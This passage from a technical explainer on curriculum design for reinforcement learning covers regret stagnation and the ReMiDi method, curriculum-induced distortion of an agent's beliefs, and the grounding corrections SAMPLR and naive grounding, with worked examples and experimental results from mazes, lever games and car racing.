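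In the second setting, half of the randomly generated levels are T-mazes and half are ordinary mazes. The agent has a memory and sees a 5-by-5 window of the maze. Robust prioritized level replay soon trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agent did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes. ReMiDi selected T-mazes at first, then stopped, and its agent solved more of the test mazes.

In the third setting, half of the generated mazes blindfold the agent by replacing its observations with zeros. Under standard replay, the agent trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels and again did worse than under ReMiDi, but it could still solve many test mazes with normal observations. Stagnation is therefore less harmful when the skills the agent learns on the levels that dominate training also work elsewhere.

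The fourth setting is a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In half the levels, the agent can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for pulling that lever and loses 1 for pulling any other. In the other half, it can't see which lever is correct, and the gains and losses are ten times larger. Guessing at random in these levels has a regret of 20 × 63/64, or about 19.7, while regret in a level where the correct lever is visible can't exceed 2.

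Both methods succeeded in about 1 in 64 hidden levels, which is the best possible rate. In the visible levels, ReMiDi always chose the correct lever, but standard replay failed because it had almost never trained on them. Both policies satisfy minimax regret, although the standard replay policy guesses even when the correct lever is visible.

The higher stakes make the failure easier to produce, but minimax regret also allows it when the stakes are equal. Random guessing then has a regret of about 1.97 in both kinds of level, so a policy that always guesses still satisfies the objective. But training would probably work better with equal stakes, because the adversary would have no initial reason to favour the hidden levels.

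The last setting uses four simulated robot bodies. In one kind of level, the robot must walk forward while the simulator distorts its actions. In the other, it must guess the correct sign of one action, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The robot can tell which kind of level it is in. The table gives the average walking return without distortions, over ten random seeds:

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
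|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust prioritized level replay | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Adversary that minimises return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

A coin toss in the guessing levels has a regret of 10,000, about 30 times the highest walking return in the table. The other two methods therefore trained mainly on the guessing levels.

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues did not compare ReMiDi with domain randomization, which might also have done well in the maze and lever settings because half of the randomly generated levels there were useful. The experiments are good evidence that ReMiDi fixes a fault in regret-maximising adversaries, but they don't test it when useful levels are also rare, which is when minimax regret is most needed. A suitable test would add T-mazes to the corner task at a small α and measure whether ReMiDi's later buffers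 fill with revealing mazes.

### Conditions for using ReMiDi

ReMiDi has to check whether a trajectory could have come from an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly because their environments were deterministic. If chance affects the outcome, two runs of the same level can produce different observations. For such cases, the researchers suggest treating the random seed as part of the level, or training a model to estimate how likely a trajectory is under each earlier buffer. Errors in that model could make the agent relearn behaviour it should keep, or stop it from correcting behaviour it should change.

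The guarantees also apply only at equilibrium. ReMiDi needs one equilibrium per stage, and the number of stages could in theory be as large as the number of levels. In the experiments, each stage ran for a fixed time, and ReMiDi used two to four buffers.

Beukman and colleagues built their environments to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some, they explain, one policy can do well in every level. In others, the regret estimates are too inaccurate for the adversary to concentrate on levels with irreducible regret. They expect stagnation to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

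Inaccurate estimates don't always help, though. Max-latest, the agent's best recorded return minus its current average, gives a T-maze a score of about 1 once an agent that chooses turns at random has won there, which happens almost immediately because each attempt takes one move. A revealing maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese scores 0. With this estimator, T-mazes would displace revealing mazes even if a wrong turn carried no penalty and the T-mazes' true regret was only 0.5.

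### Newer scores and the coin toss

Work since 2024 has mostly changed how adversaries score levels instead of developing ReMiDi further. The most common replacement for regret is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Mitsides and colleagues use it in their survival game, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents it as viable for driving, where rewards often follow sparse events such as collisions. In both cases, the reason is that the regret scores used in practice are unreliable, not that some regret is irreducible.

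Ranking levels by learnability solves the lever problem but not the T-maze problem. A hidden lever level has a success rate of 1/64 and a learnability of only 0.015, so it soon ranks below levels that the agent is starting to master. But an agent that turns left or right at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum learnability of 0.25. Because the agent can never improve on both T-mazes together, they stay at the top of the ranking.

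Monette and colleagues cite regret stagnation as one reason to consider alternatives to regret, and they extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes by treating it as the variance of the agent's returns. Raw variance would bring back the lever problem, because with stakes of 10, random guessing in a hidden level has a variance of about 6.2, while the variance in a visible level can't exceed 1.

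The entropy term in their NCC method gives some protection by spreading the adversary's choices over more levels. With h = 0.05, a T-maze with a regret of 1 gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a revealing maze with a regret of 0.9, so the revealing maze stays in training. But if the revealing maze's cheese is so far away that its regret is only 0.37, the T-maze gets about 300,000 times its weight. Beukman and colleagues likewise expect stronger entropy terms to improve performance without removing the underlying limitation.

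Yuan and colleagues' PACE, which scores a level by how far a trial update moves the policy's weights, probably has the same weakness. For a simple policy with one adjustable preference between left and right, the return in a single T-maze changes fastest when the two turns are equally likely, so the trial update is largest for the coin-tossing policy, which can't improve on both mazes at once.

Mead and colleagues score unsolved levels 0, but this rule would not exclude T-mazes, because an agent that picks a turn at random solves them half the time. Beukman and colleagues' reasoning suggests that Mead and colleagues' more accurate regret estimate could even make stagnation more likely in environments with hidden information.

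Training partly on randomly generated levels is a less demanding safeguard. Monette and colleagues observe that replay methods tend to work best when some of these levels are included. This would give an agent continued practice on ordinary mazes but little practice on rare ones. If 20% of training levels are random and α is 0.001, revealing mazes make up only 0.02% of training.

### Recognising stagnation in a training log

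In the lever game, a log of standard replay would show regret in the replayed levels flat at about 19.7, a buffer made up almost entirely of hidden levels, and success in visible levels still close to 1 in 64. To detect this pattern in another task, a designer should record three things throughout training:

- the average regret in replayed levels
- the share of each kind of level in the buffer
- the return on a fixed set of test levels of every kind

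Regret can level off above zero because the agent cannot tell levels apart or because it is struggling with levels that are hard but learnable, and the curve looks the same in both cases. To find out which is happening, the designer can train a copy of the agent on the same buffer with the hidden information added to its observations, such as a marker for the side of the T-maze that contains the goal. If the copy's regret falls close to zero, missing information caused the plateau, but if it stays high, the levels are probably hard for some other reason.

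If the deployed agent could have the same information, for example from an extra sensor, the best solution is to add it permanently, because this removes the irreducible regret. Otherwise, the designer can exclude the ambiguous levels if they will never occur in deployment, or use ReMiDi if they might.

Beukman and colleagues suggest that a plateau in regret could signal when to start ReMiDi's next buffer, although they used a fixed schedule. If ReMiDi switches while the first buffer still contains revealing mazes where the mouse heads for the corner, it stops updating the policy on those trajectories and may preserve the wrong goal. Before each switch, the designer should check that the remaining regret comes from levels the agent can't tell apart.

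## How a curriculum can distort the agent's beliefs

An agent that cannot observe an important fact has to act on how often that fact is true. It learns this frequency from its training levels, but an adversary that chooses levels by regret changes how often the fact is true in them. The agent may therefore start deployment with the wrong expectations, even if it has every skill the task requires. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this mismatch between training and deployment *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, where the curriculum is the changing selection of levels that the agent trains on.

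Their opening example is a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have ice, which the car can't see in advance. Icy roads are difficult, so an adversary might choose them often. This would give the car useful practice, but the car might also learn to expect ice everywhere and drive slowly in fair weather.

### Choosing a fruit at the wrong odds

In a simpler example from the same paper, an agent must eat an apple or a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and the agent can't see which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns 0. In deployment, the apple is correct in 70% of levels. Always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The best policy is therefore to always eat the banana, although it is usually the wrong fruit.

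If the apple is correct in a share q of levels, it is the better choice when 3q > 10(1 − q), or when q is above 10/13 (about 77%). The true share is 70%, only slightly below this. If a curriculum raises q to 80%, choosing the apple yields an average reward of 2.4 in training, while choosing the banana yields 2.0. An agent that learns to choose the apple from this curriculum gets an average of 2.1 in deployment, 30% less than the 3.0 it would get by choosing the banana.

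A regret-maximising adversary changes q. If the agent always eats the banana, its regret is 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels, so the adversary chooses apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret is 10 in banana levels, so the adversary switches to banana levels.

At equilibrium, the agent chooses the apple with a probability x that makes its regret equal in both kinds of level:

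3(1 − x) = 10x, so x = 3/13

The regret is then 30/13, or about 2.31, whichever fruit is correct. The adversary makes the apple correct in 10/13 of levels, the only share at which the agent gains nothing by changing its mixture. In deployment, this mixture earns

(3/13) × 2.1 + (10/13) × 3.0 ≈ 2.79

The shortfall of 0.21 is the largest that Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem for partial observability allows when ε is 0. It equals the lowest achievable maximum regret, 2.31, minus the irreducible regret in deployment, 2.1.

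### When changing the odds does no harm

Write τ for the agent's history, meaning its observations and actions so far, and P̄(θ) for the probability of level θ in deployment. The expected value of a policy π after history τ is proportional to

Σ over θ of P̄(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ)

A curriculum replaces P̄(θ) with its own probabilities and leaves the other two factors unchanged. Jiang and colleagues count this shift as a problem if it changes which policy is best after some history. In the fruit game, a shift from 70% to 75% is harmless, but a shift from 70% to 80% is a problem.

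No change in the frequencies matters if two conditions hold:

- The history settles which level the agent is in, so P(τ | θ) is zero for every other level.
- The curriculum and deployment *share support*, meaning that they give a positive probability to the same levels.

The sum then has only one term, and changing P̄(θ) multiplies that term by a positive constant, which can't change the best policy. The 2022 paper says that P(τ | θ) must equal 1 for the correct level. Jiang's 2023 thesis corrects this to allow any positive value, since chance can make a history unlikely even in the level that produced it.

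In the paper's terms, *aleatoric parameters* are facts that the agent's history does not determine. A fact may remain unknown because the environment is random or because finding out would take too many resources. It may also be unknown one moment and known the next, as when a car drives onto a patch of ice.

In the corner task, the mouse sees the whole maze, so its first observation identifies the level. An adversary can therefore raise the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 50% without changing the best action in any maze.

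The shared-support condition is less certain to hold. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation breaks it, because the adversary stops choosing some levels that occur in deployment.

### Drawing hidden facts at their true frequency

The simplest correction is to let the adversary choose everything about a level except the hidden facts, which the program draws afresh at their deployment frequencies. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. In the fruit game, the adversary could choose the number of rooms, but the apple would be correct 70% of the time.

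The experiment used a version of the game built with MiniHack, a toolkit for making small tasks from the computer game NetHack. The agent crosses up to eight rooms and chooses a fruit in the last one. It has to kick locked doors open, which takes a random number of kicks, and it injures itself if it kicks a wall by mistake. An episode lasts at most 250 steps. An agent that starts training with eight rooms rarely reaches the fruit, so a curriculum that varies the number of rooms should help.

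After 200 million training steps, averaged over ten runs, the methods differed clearly:

- Domain randomization, which draws every level at the true frequencies, levelled off at a return of about 1.0.
- Robust prioritized level replay did worst. The share of apple levels in its curriculum swung widely, and the agent never settled on the banana.
- Replay with naive grounding moved on to levels with more rooms, solved more complex layouts in testing, and learned to eat the banana whenever it reached the last room.

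Naive grounding combined a curriculum with the correct odds. Domain randomization also had the correct odds but gave the agent too little useful practice. Ordinary replay had a curriculum, but its odds were unstable.

Jiang and colleagues also made the apple correct in 50% and 30% of levels, and ordinary replay did less harm the further the share fell below 77%. They explain that a larger shift is then needed to reverse the best choice. In the equilibrium calculation, however, the harm grows as the share falls. The minimax-regret mixture earns 0.21 less return than always choosing the banana when the apple share is 70%, 0.81 less at 50% and 1.41 less at 30%. The agents in the experiment therefore probably lost return because the curriculum kept changing, rather than because they had reached the equilibrium mixture.

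Naive grounding is enough for this task because the hidden fact, which fruit is correct, affects only the final reward. Ice, however, changes what happens throughout a drive. If the program draws ice only at its true frequency, the car gets little practice driving on it.

### SAMPLR: practice on rare levels with the true odds

Jiang and colleagues' second correction, *Sample-Matched PLR* or SAMPLR, lets the adversary keep control of the hidden facts but changes what the agent learns from them. It adds a *belief model*, which gives the probability of each possible current state s, given the agent's history and the true frequencies:

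B(s | τ) = Σ over θ′ of P̄(s | τ, θ′) · P̄(θ′ | τ)

Here θ′ stands for the hidden facts alone. The second factor comes from Bayes' rule, with the deployment frequencies as the prior. Training follows the loop of robust prioritized level replay, including the cycles that score new levels without updating the policy. The difference is in the replay cycles, where each step of play works as follows:

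1. Calculate the probabilities of the hidden facts from the agent's history in the replayed level.
2. Draw a set of hidden facts from those probabilities, and set a second simulator to the current state with the drawn facts.
3. Apply the agent's action in the second simulator, and record the reward and the next state.
4. Apply the same action in the replayed level, which determines the agent's next observation.
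5. Use the recorded outcomes, and not the real ones, to update the policy and the level's regret score.

The adversary therefore chooses which situations the agent practises, but the agent learns what to expect next from the true frequencies. In the driving task, suppose each track has its own chance of ice per tile, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of 6%. If five of the first ten tiles a car crosses are icy, the updated distribution is Beta(6, 20), with a mean of 23%. The second simulator lays ice on the tiles ahead at that average rate, even if the adversary picked a track with ice on half its tiles. After ten dry tiles, the average would be 4%.

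The update uses the same one-step differences between outcome and prediction as positive value loss:

r′ + γ · v(s′ₜ₊₁) − v(s′ₜ)

where the prime marks outcomes from the second simulator. The 2022 paper and the thesis both print this formula without the discount and with the two predictions swapped, so anyone implementing SAMPLR should use the standard form. The algorithm also adds up these differences over several steps of the real drive, which still follows the replayed level's ice. The correction is therefore exact if the value network is, and approximate otherwise.

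Jiang and colleagues compare SAMPLR to *off-belief learning*, a method for cooperative games. Agents that train together tend to develop private codes, using arbitrary moves to pass information to their partners. Off-belief learning prevents this by training each agent as if its partners had so far followed a fixed policy, such as moving at random. SAMPLR treats the adversary as the partner and trains the agent as if the adversary had drawn the hidden facts at their true frequencies.

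### What the SAMPLR theorem guarantees

Let Ū(π | τ) be a policy's expected return after history τ when the hidden facts follow their true probabilities. SAMPLR looks for the policy with the highest average Ū(π | τ) over the histories the curriculum produces. A policy can choose its action separately after each history, so one that maximises this average also maximises Ū(π | τ) for every history in the curriculum.

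The main theorem adds a worst-case guarantee. Write Ū_θ(π) for the average of Ū(π | τ) over the histories that occur in level θ. If π is within ε of the best on the levels where it falls furthest short, then

Ū_θ(π) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε

for every other policy π′ and every level θ that can occur in deployment. The proof takes one step. The adversary has already chosen the levels with the largest shortfall, so no other level can have a larger one.

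Training at the true frequencies guarantees only that the average shortfall is at most ε. A policy that loses the full return on very icy tracks could meet that condition if such tracks are rare enough, but it would fail SAMPLR's condition. SAMPLR's guarantee, like those for PAIRED and replay, holds only at equilibrium.

In theory, SAMPLR's scores should also reduce regret stagnation, because once the agent makes the best bet at the true odds, a level where the bet happens to lose has no regret by this measure. But the SAMPLR experiments estimated regret with positive value loss, which also counts lucky outcomes, so levels with high stakes could still score highly. Beukman and colleagues did not test SAMPLR.

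The method has two main requirements. The simulator must be able to start from any given state, which most can do or can be adapted to do. The designer must also know the true frequencies of the hidden facts, for example from the rules of a game or from records of real roads. If the designer's estimate is wrong, the error carries over to the trained policy.

When only a few samples from deployment exist, a looser approach is to keep returning to them during training. *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains robots by alternating between reference tasks from the target domain and synthetic tasks. This keeps the curriculum close to deployment but doesn't by itself correct what the robot learns from the synthetic tasks.

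### Results on black ice

Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR in a car-racing game in which any tile of the track can have black ice. The car can't accelerate or brake on ice, and the ice doesn't appear in its camera image. The chance of ice per tile varied between training tracks and followed a Beta(1, 15) distribution. It exceeds 20% on only 3.5% of such tracks, and 40% on about one in 2,100.

After 5 million training steps, they tested the agents on copies of Formula 1 tracks, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives average returns over ten runs:

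| Chance of ice per tile | Domain randomization | Ordinary replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training, 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding at the true frequencies and did significantly better when at least 40% of tiles were icy. Both methods give the agent the correct odds, so the difference is probably due to the extra practice on ice. SAMPLR took 42 hours per run, compared with 24 for the other methods, because of its second simulator.

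Ordinary replay had the lowest average in every row. The difference between it and domain randomization could be due to chance, but it scored 75 points lower than naive grounding at the true frequencies, with a standard error of about 22.

The shift was the opposite of the one in the paper's opening example. Ordinary replay gave the car less ice than domain randomization or naive grounding did, so the car had no reason to become too cautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret was higher on dry tracks because regret grows with the available returns, which are higher on dry tracks. A designer therefore can't predict the direction of a shift by knowing which levels are hardest. The car may have done badly because it expected too little ice or because it had too little practice on ice, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

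The driving network also fits the theorem poorly, because the theorem assumes that the agent can use its whole history. Jiang and colleagues describe a stack of convolutions without memory, which can't count the icy tiles the car has crossed. SAMPLR's advantage on icy tracks is good evidence that the method teaches better driving on ice, but weak evidence that the car learned to update its expectations during a drive.

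### A proxy goal or a useful clue

Minimax-regret training exposes a proxy goal by raising the share of revealing levels, which also changes the agent's odds of meeting such a level in training. Whether this change corrects or misleads the agent depends on what the agent can see.

In the dish task from the 2025 experiments, the mouse can see both the cheese and the dish, so it has no reason to go to an empty dish. But suppose a cover hides the cheese, and the cheese is on the dish in 99% of deployment levels. The dish is then the best clue to where the cheese is. Touching an empty dish still ends the episode, and a mouse that searches elsewhere finds any cheese that is there. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that always goes to the dish earns 0.99 on average. The minimax-regret policy goes to the dish half the time and earns 0.5.

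If the cheese were on the dish in 1% of deployment levels, the first mouse would earn 0.01 and the second would still earn 0.5. The second mouse's cautious policy is therefore valuable when the frequency may reverse, although it wastes reward when the designer knows the frequency. SAMPLR and naive grounding need a frequency to match, so they can't help when it may reverse. This limits their use against goal misgeneralization, where the worry is often that deployment will differ from training in unknown ways.

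A curriculum can break the link between a clue and the hidden fact even when the frequencies are right. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) show this in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, using a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each step, a hidden variable makes the box yellow with probability 1/4 and blue with probability 3/4. Pushing the box into the goal earns 10 when it is yellow and loses 10 when it is blue, so the agent should wait for yellow.

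A curriculum that simply paints the box yellow leaves the hidden variable unchanged. Pushing a yellow box then earns

(1/4) × 10 − (3/4) × 10 = −5

on average, and the agent learns never to push. Li and colleagues tested four curriculum generators, including prioritized level replay, and agents failed to learn the task with all of them. The same happened in a maze where the goal's colour shows whether stepping on it will pay. When the researchers stopped the generators from editing the colours, all four trained successful agents in both tasks.

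Their method finds safe edits using a diagram of which variables affect which, so the designer doesn't need to know the probabilities. A variable is safe to edit if, once the agent's action and current observations are known, the edit carries no further information about later rewards. In Sokoban, starting positions meet this condition, but the colour of the box does not.

When an adversary with broad editing powers moves the dish away from visible cheese, the mouse learns not to use the dish as a proxy for the cheese. When the cheese is hidden, the same edit teaches the mouse to ignore a good clue to where the cheese is. A sensible way to limit the adversary is to let it control features that the agent can see when it acts, and to sample hidden features at their real frequencies when those are known. When they are unknown, the designer has to decide how much average return to give up for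 a cautious policy.

### Testing what the agent expects

Ordinary measures of training progress are unlikely to reveal the problem. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), for example, examines whether methods that stabilise optimisation help an agent keep adapting as its levels change, but an agent could adapt smoothly and still learn the wrong probabilities.

A more direct check is to record how often each hidden fact holds in the levels the agent trains on, and compare that with deployment. The record should cover all of training, because a curriculum that alternates between 40% and 100% apple levels averages the correct 70%. It should also include what the agent meets, such as the share of icy tiles among those the car drives over.

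A second run that adds naive grounding and changes nothing else then shows whether the difference matters. If the grounded agent gets clearly more reward at the true frequencies, the shift in hidden facts is probably the cause. Testing at several frequencies helps identify the direction of the shift, because a car that expects too much ice would be slow on dry tracks, while one that expects too little would lose the most reward on icy ones.

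Researchers can also test an agent's expectations directly by giving it fixed histories and comparing its choices with exact probabilities. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) did this with small language models in a text game. A key normally opens a chest four times out of five. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a different tool does. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the probability that it has changed is 21% after one failed attempt with the key and 57% after two.

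The team first trained the models to imitate a player that switches tools with exactly these probabilities. The models chose the other tool 22% of the time after one failure and 56% of the time after two. For a lock that changes in 30% of games, they switched more readily, again close to the exact probabilities. The models had learned the frequencies in their training data accurately, and they would presumably have learned distorted frequencies just as well.

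Reward training then made the models' choices more decisive. They switched 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two, because switching has the higher expected reward only when the probability that the lock has changed is above about 44%. A reward-trained agent's choices therefore show only whether its estimate of that probability is above or below the threshold, not the estimate itself.

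The point at which the agent switches is more informative. With one attempt left, the best policy is to switch after two failures if the chance of a changed lock is 5%, but after one if it is 30%. An agent trained on a curriculum with 30% changed locks would probably switch after one failure in deployment, where the true chance is 5%. On a last attempt, it would then succeed 21% of the time with the other tool, compared with 63% if it tried the key again.
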